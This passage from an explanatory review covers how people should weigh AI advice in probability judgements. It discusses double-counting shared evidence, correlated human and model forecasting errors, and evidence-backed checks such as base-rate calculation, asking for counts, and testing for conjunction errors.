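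A related problem is counting shared evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's advice as independent when both rely partly on the same information. In the mammogram problem, a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 10 and gives a probability of 9%. If a woman who has worked this out shows the result to a chatbot, it may reply that the result points to cancer. If she treats that reply as a second test, she multiplies the odds by 10 again and arrives at about 50%. In this model, when the overlap is moderate, a weak adviser makes decisions worse even though its advice contains real information, but a strong enough adviser still helps.

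Uncertainty about the adviser's quality makes shared errors more costly. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, derive when a forecaster can be sure of gaining from a model whose accuracy is not precisely known:

shared error < model's link to the truth × share of the forecaster's variation that is error

The first two terms are covariances, which measure how far two quantities vary together, and the forecaster has to assume the worst plausible value of each. If half the variation in someone's forecasts is error, the model's link to the truth must be more than twice the shared error. For a better forecaster, with error making up only a tenth of the variation, the link must be more than ten times the shared error. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any dependable link to the truth is enough. On real forecasting questions,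 human and model errors went in the same direction. Instructions to the model, such as to look for factors that others had missed, reduced this tendency but did not reliably remove it.

### Safeguards with some evidence

Models do well on textbook problems when given the base rate and the test's error rates. In Rodman and colleagues' hypothetical case, GPT-4 correctly answered 2% almost every time. Clinicians given the same numbers had a median answer of 95%, so supplying the numbers is not enough for people. A calculated probability may help them more. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, clinicians first judged patients unaided, and 56% of their estimates were higher than those of a statistical formula. After seeing the formula's probability and the result of a home test, they changed 52% of their decisions, and the share of patients they asked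 to come in fell from 41% to 20%. Because they received both together, the effect of the probability alone is unknown.

Asking the model to compute the answer has strong but narrow support, since it restored GPT-4o's use of Bayes' rule on one type of problem. General instructions to be careful have less support. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the probability that a defendant was guilty. Both models' ratings depended on the order of the evidence, and prompts that stressed legal expertise or careful deliberation did not reliably fix this. A user can also ask for the answer as counts of people, which makes the working easier to check. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) describes a study in which sixth-graders given counts solved such problems as well as adults given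 probabilities.

A user can check for conjunction errors by asking for the probability of A and of "A and B" in separate conversations. If the second number is higher, at least one of them must be wrong, and the user can see this without knowing the right answer. This check would have caught GPT-5's conjunction errors in the election survey. It doesn't show which number to correct, and it misses wrong estimates that are consistent with each other. No experiment seems to have tested whether people who use it make better decisions.

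A person's opinion and the model's should be more independent if the person answers first and doesn't tell the model their guess. The evidence for this is the small analysis in which a model repeated clinicians' diagnoses. Training people to use AI is not enough. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14–18 percentage points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of training.

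A model's general reliability is also a poor reason to accept a particular answer. In *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026) argue that people who accept an answer for this reason are neglecting a base rate, like someone who answers 90% to the mammogram problem because the test catches 90% of cancers.
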